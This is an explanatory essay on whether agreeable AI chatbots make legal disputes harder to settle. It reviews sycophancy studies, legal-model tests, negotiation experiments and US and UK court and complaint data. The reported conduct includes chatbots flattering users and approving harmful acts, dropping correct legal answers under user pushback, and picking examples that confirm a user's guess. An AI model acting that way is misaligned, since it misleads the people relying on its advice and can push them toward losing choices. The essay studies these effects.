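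One remedy would be for models to ask better questions, but apart from OpenAI's, the well-known models asked fewer than half of the questions the experts thought necessary. The leaderboard includes no human lawyers, so it does not show how much a client would lose by using a chatbot instead of a lawyer.

The models did worst with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk. They did nearly as well with clients who challenged the lawyer as with cooperative ones. One reluctant client gave evasive answers about an online report and a photograph, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the client's claim. It treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photo as identifiable, although the client had established neither.

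An AI adviser may abandon a correct answer if the user dislikes it. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* describes a legal model that ranked second-safest on a standard test of resistance to claims of authority. When users kept disagreeing, the model maintained its correct answers on fewer than 7% of the questions. A landlord told that his deductions are excessive could get such a model to change its answer by objecting a few times.

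### The odds each side would hear

None of these tests measures the expectation gap, because a chatbot could sympathise with both the tenant and the landlord and still give them the same forecast. To measure the effect on forecasts, researchers would have to ask a model for the chance of winning, or the likely award, once as the claimant and once as the defendant. No published test seems to have done so.

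Some studies come close to testing what AI advisers tell each side of a dispute. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) includes a user who asks whether to sign a settlement in a workplace dispute, but the prompt gives the model a 60% chance of a good outcome. Only the wording changes, to stress either what the user might gain or what they might lose. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examines how models summarise legal material when given a role such as defence attorney. It treats selective use of the facts as a greater risk than plain agreement. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026), the user has made a bet with a friend and the model must name the winner, so it can favour the user only at the friend's expense. Favouring one side in a lawsuit also comes at the other's expense, but the outcome is much harder to look up.

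Researchers could use the Texas motorcycle case to test whether a model's predicted award depends on which side the user is on. They could give the model the same 27 pages twice and change only the sentence that states the user's side. Any consistent difference between the two predicted awards would be due to the user's role. They could then replace the file with each party's own summary of it, and any further difference would come from one-sided input. They could compare the results with the $14,527 gap between the students' predictions.

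Two opponents may also get different forecasts because they ask different models. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which models decided the same 99 disputes between a consumer and a platform. ChatGPT ruled for the consumer in three and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Its successor, Opus 4.8, reached a different result from Opus 4.7 in 11 cases, ten of which the consumer had won under the older model.

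If the consumer asked Claude and the platform asked ChatGPT, they would hear contradictory verdicts in at least 11 of the 99 disputes, and in most of those each side would hear that it should win. If they swapped chatbots, each would mostly hear that the other side should win, which would make a settlement easier. When people choose chatbots without knowing which way they lean, these differences widen the spread of the expectation gap without changing its average. The wider spread can still prevent settlements. In the earlier example, where 9% of cases could not settle, increasing the spread from 0.15 to 0.20 would raise that share to 16%, as much as a five-point rise in the average gap would.

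## What the advice does to the person who receives it

A chatbot that sides with its user makes settlement harder only if the user believes it and acts on it. Two large studies from spring 2026, neither of which dealt with lawsuits, seem to conflict on whether that happens. In one, people who heard that they had acted well became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. In the other, people with opposite views who used a chatbot that favoured each user's view still ended up closer together than people who had no advice.

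### How often chatbots approve

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of something the user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

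The models approved 49 percentage points more often than people did, a difference that is easy to misread when written as "49% more often". On the general requests, human advisers approved 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, which is more than twice the human rate. A chart that The Decoder reproduces shows a range from 38 to 55 points above the human rate. On the Reddit posts, where human approval was zero by design, the models approved 51% of the time. They approved of the harmful acts 47% of the time.

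These rates leave out answers that neither approved nor disapproved. For a typical model, the rate on general requests is based on only about 885 of the 3,027 questions, so people who ask an open question will often get no judgment either way.

### Surer of being right, and less ready to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they were the poster in one of four quarrels from Reddit. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had approved of the poster's behaviour. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong, as the Reddit readers had, and then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their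 own behaviour.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of what the person had done. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

The table compares people who heard approval with people who heard disapproval.

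| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which come closest to a real dispute. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Judging by the percentages, people who heard disapproval of their conduct in a real quarrel still rated themselves at about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale. When the quarrel was imagined, the average after disapproval was between 3.3 and 3.6.

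A friendly tone made no significant difference to either rating, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. People trusted replies labelled as AI less, but those replies influenced them just as much. Labelling the advice as AI-written would therefore probably not protect a tenant from flattery.

The messages participants wrote are the closest these experiments come to measuring behaviour. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving advice. The approving advice was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A landlord who never hears the tenant's view is more likely to make an offer the tenant will refuse.

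People rated the quality of the approving advice 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. They did not seem to notice the bias. Powers Health's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026) reports that participants rated the approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. This is worrying because approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

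### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether a chat changes what people choose, compared with no chat. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each one ten of 30 tasks. The tasks came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks to favor a particular result.

In one task, for example, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. She first says whether she is leaning towards sending a little or a lot. Then she either decides straight away or first chats for about three minutes with a normal chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The chatbots differed only in that the sycophantic one had an added instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each participant experienced all three conditions, in different tasks.

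The normal chatbot was sycophantic too. On average, it agreed with users and flattered them in all 30 tasks, and 62% of its arguments supported the side the user already leaned toward. The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between the final choices of people with opposite leanings.

| | No chat | Normal chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | none given | 62% | 77% |
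| Distance between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The normal chatbot reduced the distance between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimates showed a reduction in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten were significant on their own, even by a lenient standard. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the distance was about the same as with no chat. So sycophancy pushed people apart, but something else in the advice brought them together at least as strongly.

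Part of the 0.22 is an artefact of three tasks that offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards an option already picks it, their choices can only move away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with people's confidence in each option, the effect fell to 0.13, which is still a clear narrowing.

Their explanation is that the chatbot told people things they had not considered. Although it favoured the user, nearly four in ten of its arguments opposed the user's leaning, and those are the arguments the user is likely to have overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the normal chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Extra time to think does not seem to explain the result, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer.

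People also became more certain that they had made the right choice. Someone can therefore leave a chat with a more moderate view and hold it more firmly. If a claimant lowers her estimate of her chances, settlement becomes easier, but the extra certainty could make her slower to revise that estimate again when the other side produces a new document.

### What experts expected, and what users want

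Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the experiment's result. About 85% correctly expected the normal chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82% thought the chatbot would push people further apart, and only six of the 249 predicted both that it would bring people together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect. Most of the others who expected it to bring people together thought that flattery would backfire by making people suspicious. If that were the reason, the more sycophantic chatbot would have brought people closer together than the normal one did, but it didn't.

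Flattery is only part of what an adviser gives people, so an adviser who flatters both sides may not drive them apart. The worry about lawsuits assumes that it will, as most of these experts did.

The result would matter less if everyday chatbots were more sycophantic than the one in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's normal chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the one with the added instruction. They found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024. But apart from a check on ChatGPT, they reached these models through APIs, using their own instructions. Klem and Peters found that some apps side with both parties to a quarrel about twice as often as the same company's API does, so the comparison may understate how sycophantic everyday chatbots are.

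Companies might also make their chatbots more flattering if users wanted it, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the normal one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. That seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that also suggest people prefer approval. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot on a personal problem, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, and those who did tended to say that it understood them best.

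These findings are consistent with each other if people prefer agreement to criticism but don't want much more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots either more or less flattering.

### Why both studies can be right

The most important difference between the studies is what they compared the advice with. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the other model in the imagined quarrels to be critical but polite. Suppose a woman rates herself 5 out of 7 before she gets any advice. If approval leaves her at 5 and criticism lowers her to 4, the experiment will show a one-point difference even though the flattery had no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the design cannot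 show what effect AI advice has compared with no advice.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They had found that people often read a neutral reply as mild approval. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to solve this by having a second model remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. They then ran an extra experiment, with 1,099 people, on personal conflicts. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's side. This suggests that criticism produced a good part of the differences in the earlier experiments. The evidence is not conclusive, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right or refusing to apologise.

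The more useful comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. If it replaces a candid lawyer, the gap Cheng and colleagues measured is roughly what the client stands to lose. The tenant would probably have had no lawyer, so the better comparison is with no advice, and the evidence for that comparison is more reassuring.

The studies also measured different things. Telling a researcher that you would not apologise has no consequences, and people may feel differently when they next see their sister. In 24 of the 30 tasks, by contrast, the choices had real consequences, usually money. But the amounts were mostly a few dollars, and a choice between savings and shares does not make anyone angry. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved, such as in conflicts between groups.

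Another difference is in the facts the chatbot receives. In the 30 tasks, participants could open the chat with a ready-made message that described the problem, and about 86% sent it unchanged. People who leaned in opposite directions therefore usually gave the chatbot the same facts. A landlord and a tenant would each give it different facts, so even a perfectly honest chatbot might move them further apart.

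The chatbot could also teach people more in some settings than in others. It can explain to someone how a pooled fund works and show that each dollar she puts in returns only 40 cents to her. In a personal quarrel, it can offer little beyond an opinion on her own account, because it has no other information about, for example, why her sister missed the wedding.

A legal dispute contains both kinds of question. A user may learn from a chatbot that landlords usually cannot charge for ordinary wear, that judges want receipts, or that most claims of a certain type fail. That should bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. The Financial Times' data editor has made a similar argument about AI in general, that chatbots tend to move users towards mainstream opinion and expert judgment. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) presents this argument alongside the findings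 of Cheng and colleagues. But the chatbot has no independent evidence of who lied about the wine stain, and it may simply take the user's side on that question.

The two effects could offset each other in the same person. Suppose a chatbot lowers a claimant's estimate of her chance of winning $100,000 from 60% to 55%, which reduces her minimum by $5,000. It also agrees that the defendant has treated her disgracefully, so she now wants an extra $8,000 to settle without feeling cheated. Her forecast has improved, but her minimum has risen by $3,000.

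The difference between the two studies would matter a great deal for settlement. In the earlier example of many lawsuits, the expectation gap was too wide for a settlement in 9% of cases. If advice shrank every gap by a fifth, that share would fall to about 3%. If advice moved each side's estimate five points in that side's favour, the share would rise to 25%. No experiment yet shows which of these is closer to the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap between two groups' average choices narrowed, but this may not mean that every pair of opponents moves closer.

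### Which of the 30 tasks resemble a settlement

None of the tasks has two people bargaining over an offer, but several involve part of what a litigant has to do.

The question closest to a settlement decision is about a lottery ticket that pays $3 half the time and nothing otherwise. Participants state the smallest guaranteed payment they would accept in exchange for the ticket. A claimant does the same when she decides the lowest settlement she would accept, except that she has to guess her odds and consider trial costs, and she may feel that the other side has wronged her.

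In another task, participants divide a $3 prize between the winner and the loser of a typing contest. There is a 75% chance that the winner earned the prize and a 25% chance that a coin toss decided it. One man told the normal chatbot that he was leaning towards giving the loser little. The chatbot called this understandable and asked how much the possible coin toss mattered to him, and he gave the loser 50 cents. The task is about fairness, but participants judge as outsiders because they keep none of the money.

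In a third task, the participant decides whether to reveal a true figure to someone trying to guess it, and she gains if the guess is high. A defendant with a damaging document faces a similar choice. The set also includes a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which people can gain at the group's expense. The normal chatbot brought people closer to agreement about as much in strategic and moral tasks as in the others, but participants were somewhat less keen to consult it on those tasks.

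None of these tasks assigns participants a side. In the Texas experiments, students who knew their role while they read the file settled less often than those who learned it afterwards. A participant in the lottery task has only a first impression, formed a minute earlier. It should be much easier to talk her out of it than to talk a tenant out of a grievance he has had for months. The same may be true of talking her further into it, so the tasks could understate the harm from flattery as well as overstate the benefit from information.

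### How true examples can mislead a careful listener

An adviser can make people overconfident without flattering them or saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives, if she does not know how the adviser selected it.

Suppose someone is considering several hypotheses and gives each a probability, p(h). She tells the chatbot the one she has in mind, h*, and it replies with an example, d. An unbiased chatbot would draw the example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. She cannot tell the difference, so she updates her beliefs in the usual way:

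p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

She raises the probability of each hypothesis that predicted the example well and lowers the rest. Her own hypothesis usually predicted it well, because the example was generated from that hypothesis. After many examples she becomes nearly certain of her hypothesis, whether or not it is true. Batista and Griffiths also prove that if people state each hypothesis with the probability their initial evidence gives it, the group's average belief does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth even as its members grow more confident.

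This could block a settlement in the $100,000 case. Suppose the claimant thinks that claims like hers succeed either 80% or 40% of the time, and considers both rates equally likely. She then puts her own chance of winning at 60%. The chatbot tells her about three real cases that claimants won. A win is twice as likely if the true rate is 80% than if it is 40%, so each case doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. After three cases, those odds are eight to one, and she puts her chance of winning at about 76%. The defendant still puts it at 45%. The gap is now about 31 points, just over the limit of 30, so they can no longer settle.

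If the chatbot had picked winning cases because she hoped to win, it could have found three whatever the true win rate was, so those cases should not have changed her estimate.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another set of numbers from a chatbot.

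| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However the ordinary chatbot (GPT-5.1) liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. Someone who thought the numbers went up by two might see 8, 10 and 12, which fit both her guess and the real rule, so she couldn't learn from them whether her guess was wrong. A chatbot that praised participants but had no instruction about which numbers to show did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 11.8%. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did.

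The puzzle exaggerates the danger, because confirming examples are almost useless in it and people have no other source of information. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the ordinary one was worse than none. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, which makes the large fall in confidence less certain. Still, random examples worked better than examples chosen to prove people wrong. A litigant might learn more from an unselected list of similar cases than from a chatbot that argues the other side.

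The difference from the 30 tasks may be due to how strictly the chatbot selects arguments. In those tasks, a substantial minority of the arguments the normal chatbot gave users were opposing ones. A claimant who gets four cases that support her and two or three that don't can still learn something from the slanted list.

### Weeks of advice instead of one chat

Disputes last for months, and people may consult a chatbot many times before they settle. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that thoughtless approval could do harm.

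Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one reported stronger intentions to act on the advice, but they did not become more certain of their views or less humble about what they knew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, people who had just had one sycophantic chat felt more strongly than others that they had already discussed the problem enough.

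This points to a slower way AI advice could affect disputes. A tenant might come away from the chatbot no more extreme than before, but see less need to call the friend who would have told her to take the $900. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that constant affirmation may change what people expect from each other, citing Anat Perry, who wrote *In defense of social friction*, the commentary that accompanied the paper by Cheng and colleagues in Science. But participants in Ibrahim's study spent as much time with other people as before and only enjoyed it slightly less, so it remains a guess that the tenant would not call her friend.

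### When both bargainers have an AI adviser

No experiment has come to light that gives side-affirming advice to both bargainers and counts the impasses. A few come near it.

In a master's thesis, *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, Voo (2025) had pairs of people negotiate, each with an AI assistant. One person's assistant gave honest help, while the other's secretly gave bad advice. These pairs reached a deal less often than people who negotiated directly with an AI, 95.7% of whom did. The people who got bad advice consistently failed to notice. But the experiment had only 43 participants, which probably means about ten such pairs, and it tested sabotage rather than flattery.

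*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one game, every player had an AI adviser that suggested which offers to make and which to accept. These groups gained no more from trading than groups without AI had in an earlier study. The AI's suggested offers were better than the players' own, but players often ignored or changed them.

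Players ignored advice about offers they received even more. They asked the adviser for help with 55% of their own offers but only 29% of their replies to other people's offers. In another game, an AI coach commented on what players were about to do, and they kept their first decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. If litigants behave similarly, a chatbot will influence what they demand more than whether they accept an offer. It might still cause an impasse by making opening demands more extreme. However, the players had no grievance against each other, and each game lasted nine turns, so refusing an offer did not create an impasse.

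Other work is less directly relevant. The podcast episode *AI meets Negotiation Expertise* describes an experiment in which joint gains were 84% higher when both negotiators had AI help. That is encouraging for business deals, where the parties can often find something extra to trade, but a tenant and a landlord arguing about one sum of money have far fewer such trades to find. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports on a tournament in which AI systems bargained with each other, and the aggressive ones were more likely to end in an impasse. Those systems made the decisions themselves and had no person to persuade.

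The missing experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could give pairs of people the Texas motorcycle file, assign them sides, and have both people in a pair consult a normal chatbot, both consult a neutral one, or neither consult anything. If 28% of pairs fail to settle without advice, as in the original study, detecting a rise to 38% would take about 340 pairs in each group, or some 2,000 people. With only 20 or 30 pairs per group, researchers could easily miss an effect of that size.

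## Court filings since chatbots became common

Court records show what people have done since chatbots arrived, but not what the chatbots told them. In the United States, many more people now sue without a lawyer, but there is much less evidence that their cases have become harder to settle.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, plaintiffs without a lawyer (called "pro se" in the United States) brought 11.33% of these cases. Afterwards they brought 16.94%, and by the last quarter of fiscal 2025 their share was 22.3%. The table shows average filings per quarter.

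| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civil cases | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |
| Plaintiff without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Cases with lawyers | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |

The total number of cases barely rose, so chatbots have not caused a surge in federal lawsuits. Even if the entire drop in cases with lawyers came from people filing without one instead, that would explain less than half of the 2,271 additional self-represented cases per quarter. So most of the additional plaintiffs were probably people who would not otherwise have sued in federal court. Some may still have given up a lawyer while other people hired one, which the totals would not show. A candid lawyer might have persuaded those who gave one up to settle.

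Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series because a simple before-and-after comparison could make an old trend look like an effect of AI. This method fits a line to data from the quarters before the release and extends it to estimate what would have happened without the release. It then checks for a sudden jump from that line or a change in slope.

The self-represented share had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and rose by about three points a year afterward, with no clear jump at the release itself. By the end of the period, it was roughly eight points above where the earlier trend would have put it. Adjusting for the pandemic made almost no difference.

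A gradual acceleration fits a technology that people adopt over several years, but the method cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of anything else that grew at the same time. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found the same rise in a longer run of federal records. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that their paper ignored older causes of self-representation, such as the economy. That is a fair warning, but the economy looks like a weak explanation because the self-represented share stayed near 11% through the Great Recession. A local cause is also unlikely, because in all but six states, self-represented filings were higher in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

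The rise also varied by type of case. Shah and Levy sorted cases by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where this was already fairly common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but barely moved in types where it was rare, such as patents and product liability. A chatbot can write a passable account of how an employer mistreated someone, but it is less help to a person facing years of expert testimony.

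Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while those in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Both sides lacked a lawyer in only 1,081 cases. Disputes like the deposit example, in which the tenant and the landlord both rely on a chatbot, are therefore rare in federal court. These records mostly concern advice to one side, which in the basic model does less damage than advice to both.

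### Looking for AI in the text

Researchers have looked for signs of AI use in the complaints themselves, because a rise in filings without lawyers doesn't prove that people used AI. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 self-represented complaints on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate. By this measure, AI accounts for 13.9% of free-form complaints and 4.3% of those on a court's standard form.

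The flag is unreliable for any single complaint. About 17.5% of free-form cases that had ended were flagged, which suggests that perhaps a fifth of the flagged complaints would have been flagged without AI. The flag also misses people who asked a chatbot whether to sue and then wrote the complaint themselves, and that use of AI matters more for settlement than drafting does.

Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 federal complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. Because the detector flagged so few complaints from before chatbots were common, its results answer Georgetown Law's objection that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal text. A stronger objection is that their sample under-represents people without lawyers, whose writing may trigger more false alarms.

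*Detection Objection*, a Stanford study published in November 2026, gives a stronger reason for caution about AI detectors. Its researchers describe it in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing repeats stock phrases and uses a narrow vocabulary, so a detector has little evidence for telling AI text from human text.

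The researchers used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), to calibrate their detectors on documents that AI had certainly helped to write. They then estimated how many recent complaints were more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. People who submit invented cases are presumably careless, so this method may miss well-edited AI text. The researchers call their estimates conservative.

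They applied the method to four state courts. In Santa Clara, the share of complaints with signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco, with debt collection cases excluded in both counties. Among Santa Clara complaints from people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News. About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed there also showed signs of AI.

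State and local courts handle more than 90% of American cases, including most disputes like the one over the deposit, so these figures are more relevant to ordinary disputes than the federal figures are. But they measure only who used AI to write. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not work on the study, told Focal News that using AI "doesn't imply anything about quality".

### More dismissals, but no fewer settlements

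Cohen-Sasson compared what happened to flagged and unflagged free-form complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases.

| | Flagged as AI-drafted | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| First appearance of this plaintiff in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
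| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is less likely to be, and at first sight it suggests that chatbots encourage people to bring weak claims.

The dismissal rate does not measure impasse. Cohen-Sasson's definition of dismissal excludes settlements and voluntary withdrawals, which fall with judgments and other endings in the remaining 38.9% of flagged cases and 46.4% of unflagged ones. And if a judge dismisses a case before the defendant has answered it, the two sides may never have bargained.

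The gap may also be too large. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average. A newer case can be among the finished ones only if it ended quickly, and dismissal is one of the quickest ways for a case to end. First-time plaintiffs may make more mistakes that end their cases, whether or not they use AI.

Shah and Levy avoid the problem of newer cases by counting only outcomes within 180 days of filing, and they do count settlements. Among self-represented cases with a classified outcome in that window, the share that settled rose from about 20% before AI to about 23% afterwards. Dismissals by a judge rose from 60% to 63%, and clear losses for the self-represented side fell from 19% to 13%.

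These results are consistent with Cohen-Sasson's. If a sixth of complaints are flagged and judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only a little over one point.

So far, the federal courts resemble the first of the two hypothetical towns, where filings doubled and the same share settled. Self-represented cases that ended within 180 days roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000, and settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900. This is the best available evidence against the idea that AI advice has made lawsuits harder to settle, but it is weak. Two sides that are too optimistic to accept each other's offers will usually still be in court after six months, so a 180-day window misses most such impasses. The mix of cases also changed. If AI brought in many people with small claims that defendants were happy to pay off,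 the share that settled could rise even while the kinds of dispute that were already being filed became harder to resolve.

### Complaints to public bodies in Britain

In Britain, the best-reported figures concern complaints and requests to public bodies rather than lawsuits. In November 2026, the Guardian reported on what people in Britain call "AI clog". According to BriefTea's summary of the article, *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a caseworker for a Labour MP said that AI wrote about half the emails her office receives. Local government lawyers said complaints that used to be two pages long were often ten times longer, and some reached 200 pages.

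Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26. That is only 5% above its previous peak, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same article. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said caseloads had at least doubled in some offices. The union has a reason to stress its members' workload, and the offices that complain most are probably not typical. The increase in the length of submissions seems more widespread than the increase in their number.

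Freedman's explanation in *Drowning in slop* (2026) is that governments often make procedures hard to use, sometimes on purpose, which keeps demand down. They can then promise everyone a right of appeal because few people will use it. A chatbot removes most of the effort for the person complaining but not for the official who has to reply. Freedman reproduces a chart of twelve government services around the world where applications or complaints have surged, but notes that AI may not be the only reason.

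A longer complaint is not necessarily harder to resolve, and may be easier if it includes the relevant dates and documents. But the UK Information Commissioner's Office says AI-written requests are often repetitive and contain invented information, so officials struggle to work out what the person wants, according to 凤凰网. That makes it hard for a council to offer something that would satisfy them.

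There are similar concerns in Australia. *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* (Hindustan Times, 2026) focuses on the Federal Court of Australia and links chatbot use by self-represented litigants to pressure on the courts. No Australian count comparable to the American ones has been found.

### Why more people are filing

Chatbots could have increased filings in at least three ways: by making complaints easier to write, by helping people with sound claims who could not manage the paperwork, and by telling people that their claims were stronger than they were. Only the last depends on agreeable advice. All three may apply, even to the same person, but they would affect settlement differently.

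| Reason for the additional filings | Strength of the additional claims | What claimants expect and accept |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper drafting | Weaker or smaller on average, since less is needed to justify the effort | Realistic forecasts, and the same offers as before |
| Access for sound claims | About as strong as earlier ones | Realistic forecasts, though some now know to refuse a very low offer |
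| Overconfidence | Weaker than the claimants believe | Inflated forecasts, and refusals of offers that beat the eventual result |

Cohen-Sasson gives three possible causes for the extra dismissals and says the study cannot separate them. Chatbots' sycophancy may feed litigants' overconfidence, easier drafting may let more marginal cases through, and chatbots may add citations and formal language to a complaint without adding the specific facts that a federal judge looks for.

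The three reasons differ most in the last column of the table, and courts record almost none of it. A docket does not show how the plaintiff rated her chances, and rarely shows what offers she refused. Researchers would need her forecast before and after she used the chatbot, the last offer she refused, and the result. A good start would be to repeat Kiser and colleagues' comparison of last offers with verdicts for people with and without AI advice, although people who choose to consult a chatbot may have been more confident to begin with.

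Experienced lawyers could also rate a sample of complaints for merit without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. If the additional claims were as strong as the old ones, that would favour the access explanation. If they were weaker, cheaper drafting and overconfidence would both remain possible explanations.

An experiment could separate the effect of help with drafting from the effect of what a chatbot says about the case. Suppose a legal-help website gave every visitor equally good help with drafting, but randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, one that gave a neutral forecast, or one that did not discuss the strength of the claim. If more people sued after using the ordinary chatbot than after using the one with the neutral forecast, the difference would be due to what the chatbot told them about their case. A follow-up survey could record what settlement offers they received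 and whether they accepted them.

### What the additional plaintiffs may gain

Not every additional lawsuit is harmful. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panelists at a Stanford conference described American courts where three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. For most of those people, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search or nothing. Daniel Ho, a law professor who worked on the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve their complaints compared with having little access to legal knowledge.

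Vermont is an example of sound claims that probably would not have reached court otherwise. Its federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year. In fiscal 2024 it received more than 1,100, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to order the government to decide their long-delayed applications. Shah and Levy trace the increase to online guides, one of which told readers to draft the petition with Microsoft's Copilot and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Flattery had little to do with these filings, because the petitioners' applications really were delayed and anyone can check how long an application has been pending.

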